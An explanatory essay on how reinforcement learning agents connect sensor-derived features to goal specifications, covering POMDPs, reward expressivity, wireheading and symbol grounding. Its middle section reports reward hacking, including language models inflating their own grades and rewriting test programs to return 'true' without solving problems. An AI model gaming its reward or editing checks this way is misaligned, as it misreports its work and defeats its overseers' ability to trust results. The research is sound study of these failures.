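# How reinforcement learning agents connect sensed features to the features a goal specifies

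## What an agent senses, what it stores and what its goal mentions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The reward is a number, but people usually think of the task in other terms, such as "the cup is in the sink" for a kitchen robot with a camera. The robot's software computes an internal state from the camera's current and earlier pixels, and uses that state to choose the robot's movements. No pixel is labelled "cup", and usually no number in the internal state is either. Something has to connect the internal state to the features the goal mentions. Logicians, roboticists and machine learning researchers have given different accounts of what makes this connection and whether a designer has to specify it.

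### The learning loop

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe the standard framework in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step t, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state, Sₜ, and selects an action, Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward, Rₜ₊₁, and a new state, Sₜ₊₁. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's motors, its sensing hardware and the computation of its reward. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s, and the agent learns by changing this policy in response to experience.

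What the agent tries to maximise is the expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates its effect. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so a quicker route earns a slightly higher return. A smaller γ sharply shortens the agent's horizon. At ten steps a second, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds, too short for most kitchen robots to cross the room.

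This set-up rests on the reward hypothesis, the proposal that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. Abel (2020) adopts it as a working assumption in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* and explains that a goal can be expressed as a reward function that is positive when the goal is satisfied and zero or negative otherwise. For the kitchen robot, the reward is 1 if the cup is in the sink and 0 if it isn't. This rule is easy to write, but applying it requires determining at every step whether the cup is in the sink.

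The mathematical object underneath is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Abel defines it as six things, (S, A, R, T, γ, ρ₀):

- S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that move.
- γ is the discount factor, and ρ₀(s) is the probability of starting in state s.

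A state is Markov if, given that state and the current action, the earlier history makes no difference to what happens next. So a Markov state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

An example from *Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows how much a simple MDP can leave out. A robot collects empty drink cans in an office. Its learning agent has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. Searching on a high battery leaves the battery high with probability α and low with probability 1 − α. Searching on a low battery drains it completely with probability 1 − β, in which case the robot has to be rescued and the reward is −3. Each can collected earns a reward of 1, but the state includes no information about cans. The robot has sensors for detecting cans and software for interpreting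 the readings, but both are treated as part of the agent's environment, and an engineer has connected the readings to cans before the learning problem starts.

### When the world is partly out of view

In an MDP, the agent observes the state of the world directly, which an agent sensing through a camera cannot do. The usual model for this harder case is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which adds to the MDP a set of observations Ω and a function O(o | s) giving the probability of observation o when the world is in state s. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (2026) uses an eight-part definition of this kind and treats it as the standard model for decisions under uncertainty in reinforcement learning and robotics. In this definition, the reward still depends on the true state of the world, even though the agent cannot observe that state directly.

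The variables in an agent's observation need not correspond one-to-one to the facts they carry information about. In *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026), where some observations are images, the model uses one list of variables for the world and another for the observation, and the lists can differ in length. A cup's location, for example, might be a single variable in the world but spread over thousands of pixels in the image, none of which gives the location alone.

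Different world states can also produce the same observation, which is called perceptual aliasing. In Murphy's example, a robot in a maze sees a door through its camera, but many places in the maze may look like that, and each may call for a different action. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) explains that a strategy therefore has to make the same decision after any two histories that look alike. The paper simplifies the problem by giving goal states their own observation, a tick mark that appears nowhere else. This is a sensible convenience for planning research, but it assumes a sensor that detects success without error, which the kitchen robot doesn't have.

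If the agent has a correct model of the environment, there is an ideal way to cope. It keeps a belief state b, a probability for every possible state of the world, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each action a and observation o:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here the sum predicts the current state of the world, and the first factor corrects that prediction by how likely the new observation is in each candidate state. Suppose the robot's belief state gives a probability of 0.6 that the cup is in the sink, and a pot hides half of the sink, so a cup in there shows up in the image only half the time. The next image shows no cup. The probability that the cup is in the sink falls to 0.6 × 0.5 divided by (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1), or about 0.43, even though the cup hasn't moved.

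Few learning agents do this in full. Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable", and Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, stress that the belief state depends on knowing T and O, which an agent learning from scratch does not. Their alternative is any internal state z that the agent can update step by step,

zₜ₊₁ = φ(zₜ, oₜ₊₁, aₜ),

where φ is whatever update rule the designer chooses or training produces. The last four camera frames would do as an internal state. So would the belief state, which is a special case.

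### Four places where a feature can live

A feature is a property that can take different values, such as an object's colour or location. The location of a cup, for example, can appear in the world, the observation, the internal state and the goal specification (whatever states the task). Murphy gives these four the symbols w, o, z and g, and notes that the MDP simplifies by setting the first three equal. This may be why introductory treatments say so little about correspondence. When the world, the observation and the internal state are all written as s, the only correspondence left is between s and the goal.

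Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, use two maps to distinguish world states, observations and internal states. An observation process b maps world states to observations, and an inference process h maps observations to the agent's internal states. Because h receives only the observation, it must give the same internal state for any two world states that yield the same observation. The agent can tell such states apart by remembering earlier observations or moving its camera, but not by processing the same image better.

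The internal state usually also leaves out some details by design. In Abel's example, a hiker heading back to camp needs to represent having crossed the bridge, but not a passing bird. Which details are safe to drop depends on the task, so what belongs in the internal state already depends on the goal.

A goal can be specified by a reward function, a logical formula, an image of the desired outcome, a sentence, or a person's feedback. Formalisms also differ in what the goal is compared with. In a POMDP, the reward depends on the world state. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021), it depends on the history of actions and observations. In one of Murphy's diagrams, the agent computes the reward itself by comparing its internal state with its goal.

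Any two of the four places can disagree, and a kitchen is enough to show it.

| Places | A case in which they come apart |
|---|---|
| World and observation | The cup is in the sink behind a pot. The image shows no cup. |
| Observation and internal state | The image shows a handle, a rim and a chip in the glaze. The internal state tracks only "white blob low in the image". |
| Internal state and goal specification | A white bowl in the sink also produces "white blob low in the image". The goal mentions a cup. |
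| World and internal state | Someone takes the cup out while the camera points at the cupboard. The internal state still places it in the sink. |
| Observation and goal specification | A photograph of a cup leans against the tap. The image fits "the cup is in the sink", and there is no cup. |
| World and goal specification | The cup is in a washing-up bowl, and the bowl is in the sink. The goal's wording doesn't settle whether that counts. |

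Each of these cases needs a different fix. The hidden cup can be revealed by moving the pot or the camera, but not by further training on the same view. The agent did receive the information about the chipped cup, but its software discarded it, so a better internal state would help. Whoever set the goal has to fix the problem with the washing-up bowl.

An agent's internal state can also be more accurate than its current observation. If the robot put the cup in the sink before the pot arrived, it remembers correctly where the cup is, even though its current image is misleading. Zhao (2025) notes in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent has to infer its state from its history of interaction, so the inferred state may not match the full state of the environment. The mismatch is often harmless, since a robot washing one cup doesn't need to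 know the colour of the curtains.

### Two questions, and three meanings of "formalised"

In a kitchen where the cup is the only white object, the robot's internal feature "white blob low in the image" is on when the cup is in the sink and off when it isn't, and the robot does its job well. If somebody buys a white bowl, the bowl can turn the feature on when the cup is elsewhere. We could then say that the feature corresponded to "the cup is in the sink" until the bowl arrived, or that it was always a proxy feature, one that accompanied the goal's feature for a while. Choosing between these descriptions requires an account of what makes an internal feature correspond to a goal feature. Candidates include reliable co-occurrence, the causal route from the cup to the internal state, the way the robot uses the feature in acting, and the designer's intention.

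The other question is whether the correspondence must be formalised. People who argue about this often mean different things by "formalised", which has at least three readings.

On one reading, a designer writes the correspondence as a mapping from observations or states to goal features, and the system runs it. The kitchen robot's program might call a cup detector, take the centre of the detector's box, check whether it falls within the sink's coordinates, and set "cup in sink" to true or false. Researchers who study formal task specifications call such a component a labelling function. Anyone can read the robot's rule and find its faults, for instance that it goes wrong when someone holds a cup in the air between the camera and the sink.

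On another reading, the designer proves that the machine's states correspond to the world's states, and the machine itself stores no statement of this. Sinha and Mahajan give conditions that can serve as an example. They show that an agent loses nothing by acting on its internal state alone if that state predicts both the expected reward and its own next value as accurately as the whole history does. Suppose the reward is 1 when the cup is in the sink and 0 otherwise. The expected reward given the history is then the probability, given the history, that the cup is in the sink. So under the reward condition, two histories that give different probabilities can never lead to the same internal state. A designer can prove that a particular update rule φ has this property, and the running robot needs only φ. The proof can also fail, since Sinha and Mahajan point out that a fixed window of recent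 observations does not in general meet the conditions. In the kitchen, if the pot has blocked the view for longer than the window lasts, the robot has lost the evidence that the cup went into the sink.

On the remaining reading, the agent learns the correspondence between its internal state and the goal's features through training. Lu and colleagues describe a simplified version of DQN, a well-known agent that plays video games from the screen. A neural network takes the most recent few frames and outputs a value for each possible action, and training adjusts the network's weights as rewards come in. If the kitchen robot used such a network and was rewarded for cups in sinks, some pattern of activity inside the network may come to track whether the cup is in the sink. The designer specified the frames, the network, the reward and the training method, but not that pattern. Finding out whether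 the pattern exists, and whether it tracks the cup or only white blobs, requires experiments on the trained network.

One robot can combine written and learned correspondences. The cup detector in the written rule is now almost certainly a trained network, so the link from the pixels to the box is learned, and people can read only the link from the box to the sink.

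## Whether a reward is about sensor readings or about the world

The kitchen robot earns a reward of 1 when the cup is in the sink. Its learning algorithm receives only the number, with no description of what earned it. Whether the reward is about cups or only about images of cups depends on how we interpret reward numbers and on what the program that computes them takes as input.

### What a reward of 1 means

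*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) applies to goals the linguistic distinction between syntax (the form of expressions and the rules for combining them) and semantics (what the expressions mean). Abel and Ho treat reward numbers as syntax. The numbers combine over time (as a discounted sum) and over possible outcomes (as an expected value) to give each policy a value. The semantics is the preference ordering over policies that these values produce. If a programmer raises the reward for a cup in the sink from 1 to 10 and leaves all other rewards at 0, every policy's value is multiplied by ten, but the order of the policies stays the same, so the goal is unchanged.

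Reward functions that look quite different can make the same behaviour optimal. Designers often add small intermediate rewards to speed up learning, such as a bonus when a robot picks up a cup. If the robot loses nothing by putting the cup back on the table, its best policy may be to pick the cup up and put it down forever. To leave the optimal behaviour unchanged, the bonus has to be a score for the new state minus a score for the old one, so that the robot loses as much reward by undoing progress as it gained by making it.

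This account explains when two rewards express the same goal, but it doesn't connect either reward to cups. A preference over policies can be about different things depending on what is in the states or histories those policies respond to.

### Which goals a Markov reward can express

A Markov reward function depends only on the agent's latest step, with no memory of earlier ones. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who divides all the deterministic policies for an environment into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and then looks for a reward function that conveys the division to a learning agent, Bob. The reward succeeds if every acceptable policy has the same, highest value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. Abel and colleagues proved that for some environments and some sets of acceptable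 policies, no Markov reward succeeds. (Abel and Ho's informal restatement, that every finite environment has such a set, is too strong. With a single state, Alice can simply pay 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the rest.)

One such goal is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the reason: any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies is itself optimal. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then north and east are both best actions on every square, and so a staircase is optimal too. The trouble is that a position doesn't record which way the agent moved last. If Alice adds the last direction to the state, a penalty for turning does the job. (Reward machines, which come up later, add memory of this kind systematically.)

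Goals like this are not rare. When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, some sets were inexpressible under nearly every setting they tried. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that rewards made up of several numbers at each step, instead of one, can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies.

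Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences over what happens to the agent. They suppose that someone can compare any two probability distributions over finite histories of observations and actions. They then prove that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, represents these preferences if and only if five axioms hold:

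- Completeness: for any two distributions, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

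The first four are the classical axioms of expected utility. The fifth makes the utility u of a history break up into rewards. If h is a history and t·h is the same history with step t in front, then

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

The fifth axiom also rules out the same-direction goal on the original grid. Under that axiom, putting the same first step before two continuations can weaken or erase a preference between them, but can't reverse it. The same-direction goal does reverse it, because continuing north is better after a step north and continuing east is better after a step east.

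*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a goal can be expressed as a Markov reward only if it satisfies all five axioms. This excludes goals involving values that people regard as incomparable. Bowling and colleagues show that it also excludes some goals with hard limits, such as working as fast as possible while keeping average breakages below a fixed number.

### Goals about observations and goals about the world

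The histories in this theorem consist of observations and actions, and the theorem does not include the state of the world. Suppose a kitchen robot has the same history in two worlds, one with a cup in the sink and one with a photograph of a cup leaning against the tap. Any reward function of this kind must give the two worlds the same return.

Bowling and colleagues call these goals subjective because the agent can compute the reward from its own observations. In their objective version, the preferences belong to a designer who sends the agent its rewards. The designer has separate observations and may see more than the agent does. A designer standing at the sink can tell the photograph from the cup. But the preferences are still about someone's observations, and a good enough fake would fool the designer too.

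In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) distinguish two reward functions. The intended reward, R\*(s), depends on the true state of the world. The implemented reward, R̃(o), depends on an observation and is the only one used in training. The reward in a textbook POMDP depends on the state, but a machine that gives rewards has to measure something, so its reward usually depends on an observation.

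Suppose the robot's task is to keep the counter clear of dirty dishes, and a program rewards it by scoring each camera image from 0 (dishes everywhere) to 1 (no dishes in view). People keep bringing dishes, so a robot that works well averages 0.9 per step. If it holds its gripper over the lens instead, the image shows no dishes and it receives 1.0 per step while the dishes pile up. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady reward of r per step adds up to a discounted total of r/(1 − 0.99), or 100r.

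| Policy | Reward from the image, per step | Return from the image | Reward from the counter itself, per step | Return from the counter itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the counter | 0.9 | 90 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Cover the lens | 1.0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises its return covers the lens. An agent that learns better will do this more reliably, so the behaviour isn't a failure of learning.

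Making the agent more short-sighted doesn't help here either. Africa and Ting prove that if some action always gives the maximum observed reward and is always available, then it beats every honest action at any discount factor, by at least the gap between the maximum and the best honest reward. Here that gap is 0.1. The result depends on the action being available immediately. If the robot first had to spend k steps fetching tape, with no reward, covering the lens would be worth 100 × 0.99ᵏ. That is more than the 90 it would get by acting honestly if fetching takes ten steps, but less if it takes eleven. With a discount factor of 0.95, three steps would be enough to make covering the lens worth less than acting honestly.

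### An agent that can rewrite its own inputs

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study the extreme case by placing a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's sensors. Each of the agent's actions combines an ordinary action with a small program that the box runs on the incoming observation. At first the box passes observations through unchanged. The agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical learner that no computer can run in full, and they differ only in what they maximise.

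The reinforcement learning agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r̄ its expected reward from honest behaviour if the box does exist. Using the box is worth more than P. Not using it is worth less than P r̄ + (1 − P), even if honest behaviour would earn the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

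P > 1/(2 − r̄).

The threshold is about 0.91 for r̄ = 0.9, as in the kitchen, and about 0.67 for r̄ = 0.5. A higher reward for honest work means the agent needs to be surer of the box, but the agent can gain that confidence by exploring.

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent receives no reward signal. Its utility is 1 when it achieves its goal and 0 otherwise, but the test for achieving the goal takes only observations as input. The agent therefore programs the box to display observations that pass the test, whenever that is sufficiently quicker than reaching the goal. So removing the reward channel doesn't remove the problem if the goal is about observations. An agent that maximises correct predictions also uses the box, to feed itself a predictable sequence. The exception is an agent that maximises its knowledge of the environment, because it gains most from observations it could not predict,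 and a box it programmed itself supplies few of them.

Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not rigorously prove all of them. The results concern what an ideal planner would choose once it knew about the box, so they leave open whether a trained network would ever find it.

### Utility computed from a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this to caring about one's dogs while they are out of sight. The owner judges how the dogs are doing from a mental model, and has a reason to avoid delusions that would make the model wrong.

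If q is the learned model, h the history and z a possible sequence of the model's internal states, the utility is

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

The sum weighs each possible story about the hidden environment by its probability given the evidence.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains a variable s that is either true or false. It takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent earns 1 whenever its previous action matches s. If it watches s, it can predict three steps in four and has to guess the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it overwrites its observation of s, it loses track of the real variable and averages 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone. The kitchen robot would be in the same position, because its model would predict dishes piling up behind the gripper, and covering the lens would only make them harder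 to find.

For this to work, the designer has to write a utility function that refers to the right variable in a model that doesn't exist yet. In the example, the designer writes "the environment variable that is observed", and after learning, this phrase matches s. Hibbard assumes that algorithms can also match richer descriptions, such as a person's name and photographs, and accepts that a description may match nothing. A wrong match seems worse to me than no match. If "no dishes" is matched to the model's variable for what the image shows instead of its variable for what is on the counter, the robot will cover the lens again.

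The incentive to keep observing also depends on the environment. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. But the model has to be accurate. A later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of someone who models a pistol as a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

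### A corrupted reward channel

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, treat the observed reward as evidence that may be false. Their model adds a corruption function C to an ordinary MDP. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), and the agent observes

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

C_s might change nothing in most states, but in the state "lens covered" it turns a true 0 into a 1. The formalism also covers a boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race.

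Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the environment from the start. They prove that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with another in which the true reward is 1 − Ṙ instead of Ṙ and the corruption differs so that the observed rewards are the same. The agent has the same experience in both worlds and so acts the same way, which means that whatever true reward it gains in one it loses in the other. The kitchen robot's reward for covering the lens could be false, but so could its reward for clearing the counter, and the robot can't learn which from any amount of experience.

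Some assumption about the corruption is therefore necessary. Everitt and colleagues try assuming that at most q states are corrupt, but this is not enough. Even an agent that treats observed reward purely as evidence about true reward can suffer nearly the maximum regret, because in standard reinforcement learning it learns a state's reward only while in that state. Its only evidence about the reward of a corrupt state therefore comes from the corrupt state itself.

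The remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. In their example, there are two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, so the true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1). If the agent can instead observe both rewards from each state, and gets (0, 1) both times, then (0, 1) must be correct, because otherwise both states would be corrupt.

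In general, the agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. If at most q of those states give wrong reports, the majority is right. For the kitchen robot, with one possible fault, three independent viewpoints would be enough, or one person whose judgement the designer can guarantee.

This result depends on the reports being independent. The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, and that reports from most places are accurate. If three cameras feed the same cup detector, and the detector mistakes a photograph of a cup for a cup, all three will give the same wrong report. Everitt and colleagues say that systematic human errors probably need different assumptions too.

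When there is no second source, they suggest choosing at random among the options whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of taking the highest. In the kitchen example, a robot that picked at random between clearing the counter and covering the lens would average a true reward of 0.45 instead of 0. The method does much better when legitimate ways of earning a high reward greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

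### When the agent cannot affect its sensors

If the camera sits behind glass where the robot can't reach it, the robot can't cover the lens, and I think sensor-based reward is then harmless for some systems. A chess program that gets its reward from the rules of the game, for example, has nothing to cover. Africa and Ting's proof also requires an action that changes the observation directly, so it doesn't apply if every action affects observations only by changing the state of the world.

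But an agent can mislead a sensor just by changing the world. Africa and Ting cite a robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object, even though the camera worked as built. In the boat race, the game counted the targets correctly, but the targets were a poor measure of racing. So protecting the sensor isn't enough. The observed reward also has to agree with the intended one in every state that the agent can reach and might come to prefer.

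Africa and Ting also measured what happens when a trained model does control its reward. They trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarise news articles, do single-digit arithmetic and classify film reviews. In one condition, an external grader set the reward. In another, the model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward, which is in effect a delusion box with one setting. In a third, the model graded itself but received the external grade as its reward.

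On summaries, Llama's self-graded reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy, measured by word overlap with a reference summary, was about 0.05. With external grading, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Part of the gap under self-grading was ordinary overconfidence. In the third condition, where self-grades did not affect the reward, they still exceeded accuracy on summaries by about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 when they set the reward. Control over the reward did not always stop a model from doing the task. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right.

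In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had models combine given numbers into an expression that hits a target. The models earned reward when a test program passed, but they could also edit the test program or the problem itself. The researchers separately checked answers against the original problem and did not use that check in training. Of eight off-the-shelf models, only two learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Several of the others learned to cheat after first being trained on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, passed the test without solving the problem in 96.3% of cases, almost always by rewriting the test to return "true". Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all, though it had the same examples and the same access to the test.

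## Logical representation and the symbol grounding problem

A logical formula names the things a goal is about, unlike a reward number. A designer can write the kitchen robot's goal as In(cup, sink), where In is a predicate and cup and sink are the names of objects. The robot must then infer a plan that makes the formula true. The best-known robot of this kind is Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972.

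### How Shakey planned

Shakey's model of the world was a list of statements in predicate calculus, the logic of objects, properties and relations. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) lists the predicates, with entries such as inroom(o1, r2), for "object 1 is in room 2", and doorstatus(d1, open).

A program called STRIPS made the plans. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, write the task "push a box to place b" as

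∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)),

which is true if some object u is a box and is at b. They add that the predicates "have the obvious interpretation". It is obvious to anyone who reads English, but STRIPS itself contains nothing about what a box is.

An operator in STRIPS represents an action by its name, a precondition and two lists of effects. For push(u, x, y), in which the robot pushes object u from x to y, these are:

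- Precondition: AT(u, x) ∧ ATR(x). The object and the robot are both at x.
- Delete list: AT(u, x) and ATR(x), which stop being true.
- Add list: AT(u, y) and ATR(y), which become true.

A kitchen robot's operator for putting the cup in the sink might have the preconditions Holding(cup) and At(robot, sink). The operator would delete Holding(cup) and add In(cup, sink).

To find a plan, STRIPS first tries to prove the goal from the current model. If the proof gets stuck, the program looks for an operator whose add list would let the proof continue, and takes that operator's precondition as its next goal. Nilsson and Fikes trace an example in which the robot starts at a, object B at b and object C at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere except c. The plan is

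goto(a, c), push(C, c, b), push(B, b, k).

STRIPS at first leaves C's destination open, and later fills in b because the robot has to be there to push B. This saves a trip, but it puts both objects and the robot at b at the same time. The model has an axiom that one object can't be in two places, but none that prevents two objects from sharing a place. Whether real boxes would fit depends on how large an area b represents, which the formulas don't specify.

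An earlier planner by Cordell Green used the situation calculus, in which every predicate that can change takes an extra argument for the situation, as in AT(B, b, s). The axiom for goto is

ATR(x, s) → ATR(y, goto′(x, y, s)),

where goto′(x, y, s) is the situation that results from going from x to y in situation s. The program proves that some situation satisfies the goal, and the proof yields the sequence of actions that leads there. The drawback is that the axioms must also cover everything an action leaves alone, such as the boxes that stay put when the robot moves. This is the frame problem. STRIPS gets round it by keeping every statement that an operator doesn't delete, which is also an assumption about the world. If someone else takes the cup out of the sink, In(cup, sink) stays in the model until a new sensor reading corrects it. (Goals about a whole course of events need temporal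 logic, which comes up later with reward machines.)

### Where the predicates get their meaning

Logicians connect formulas to their subject matter with an interpretation function, I, which assigns an object to each name and a set of pairs of objects to each two-place predicate. The formula In(cup, sink) is true under I exactly when the pair (I(cup), I(sink)) belongs to the set I(In).

The planner never uses I. If we replaced In, cup and sink throughout with P4, k7 and k9, STRIPS would find the same plan under the new names. Under a different I, the same formulas could be about a crate in a lorry. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) criticises logical approaches in general because their formulas need grounding as much as the words they translate. Shakey's model did include readable names such as "halldoor" alongside system labels such as d1, but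 Nilsson explains that the readable names were for its users' convenience.

Perception has to link the symbols to the world, and Shakey's programmers wrote that link by hand. Vision routines located objects in television pictures, and the routines that moved the robot also updated its position in the model. Shakey estimated its position from its motors' steps, and the estimate drifted, so a separate entry recorded the likely error. In *Shakey*, Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) report that the team used the rooms' dark baseboards to correct the estimate. The team also made the world easier to perceive by painting the blocks in plain colours and choosing lighting that left almost no shadows.

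Even so, the model could stop matching the world. Applying the push operator changes only the model, but running the push routine turns the robot's wheels, which can slip. A program called PLANEX (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) therefore supervised each plan as the robot carried it out, and could detect that something had gone wrong and replan from there. Kuipers and colleagues see a wide gap between planning for a physical robot and planning that ends when the program prints the plan. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later argued that robots could do without such models, as the next section explains.

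Perception can also be described in logic. Shanahan's *Reinventing Shakey* does this for a later robot that reasons by theorem proving. The logic then covers more of the link between sensed features and the goal, but some program still has to turn the raw sensor reading into the first formula.

### Harnad's argument

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how symbols could have meaning for the machine itself, without depending on the people who interpret them. The argument has four steps:

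1. A symbol system manipulates tokens by explicit rules, and the rules respond only to the tokens' shapes.
2. People can systematically interpret the tokens as being about things. But they can do the same with the words in a book, whose meaning comes from its readers.
3. Defining a symbol in terms of other symbols only adds more symbols in need of meaning.
4. The meanings in our own heads don't depend on an outside reader. So thinking can't be symbol manipulation alone, and at least some symbols must connect to something that isn't a symbol.

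The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment supports the second step. Someone who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering Chinese messages and produces perfect replies without understanding any of them. For the third step, Harnad imagines learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more unknown characters. Learning Chinese this way as a second language would be very hard, though people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar with the help of a language they already know. Harnad thinks learning it this way as a first language would be impossible.

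The standard reply is that the symbols get their meaning once someone connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad answers that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of cognition. Shakey illustrates the difficulty, since its designers had to simplify a few rooms of painted blocks before their programs could find the blocks.

Harnad's proposed remedy combines symbols with two kinds of sensory representation. An iconic representation is an analogue copy of the pattern that an object projects onto the sensors. A system can compare these copies to judge how alike two inputs are. A categorical representation keeps only the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from things the system might mistake for them, so the system can use it to identify a horse, for example. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn these features from examples paired with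 names. The names then serve as elementary symbols, and combinations of them inherit their grounding. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes and learns that "zebra" means "horse & stripes" could identify a zebra on first seeing one.

But the network learns only from the alternatives it has encountered, and Harnad accepts that its solution is provisional. For example, "white blob" is enough to identify the kitchen robot's cup only until there is also a white bowl in the kitchen. Harnad's behavioural test for grounding requires a system to be able to discriminate, identify and describe all the objects its symbols refer to, so a robot that has never encountered a bowl hasn't passed it.

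### Whether people may supply the meaning

In Harnad's scheme, someone still has to provide the names and the feedback. Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, regards this as central to the problem. Steels argues that Shakey did connect words to things, but that its programmers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" meant and coded those meanings themselves. When a machine learns from labelled examples, people still choose the examples and the words. Steels considers the problem solved only when machines create their own categories and symbols.

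Steels and colleagues tried to show this with robots that play a guessing game about colours:

1. Two robots look at a set of colour samples. One, the speaker, picks a sample and looks for a colour category that fits it and none of the others.
2. If no category does, the speaker creates a new one around that colour. If the category has no name, the speaker makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado".
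3. The other robot, the hearer, works out which sample the word could mean and points to it.
4. If the hearer is right, both robots strengthen the link between word and category and weaken its competitors. If not, they weaken the link.

The robots start with no categories or words. In a population of 20 agents, communication became almost completely successful. Talking also made the agents' categories more similar. Agents that only practised telling colours apart, without talking, succeeded at that task, but their categories differed much more from one agent to another.

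Three years earlier, Taddeo and Floridi's *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005) reviewed eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's and one based on an earlier guessing game, and rejected them all. Taddeo and Floridi require a "zero semantical commitment", under which a machine may start with sensors, memory and learning algorithms, but nobody may build meanings into it or supply them from outside.

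Taddeo and Floridi argue that Harnad's proposal fails this condition because a supervised network gets its categories from whoever chose the training examples. An unsupervised network groups the data without labels, but it needs built-in biases, and people have to check whether the groups make sense. They also object that the guessing game shows only how robots come to share symbols that already have meaning. They point out that adding more people who have only the Chinese dictionary doesn't help anyone learn Chinese.

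This objection is weaker against Steels's colour game, in which the agents form their categories as they play. But Taddeo and Floridi also reject the reinforcement learning system CLARION because its programmer sets the tasks, the rewards and what counts as success. By that standard, the colour game also fails, because its designers decided what counts as winning. Every agent that learns from a reward its designer wrote fails for the same reason. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that nothing can meet the condition, including the solution Taddeo and Floridi proposed in 2007.

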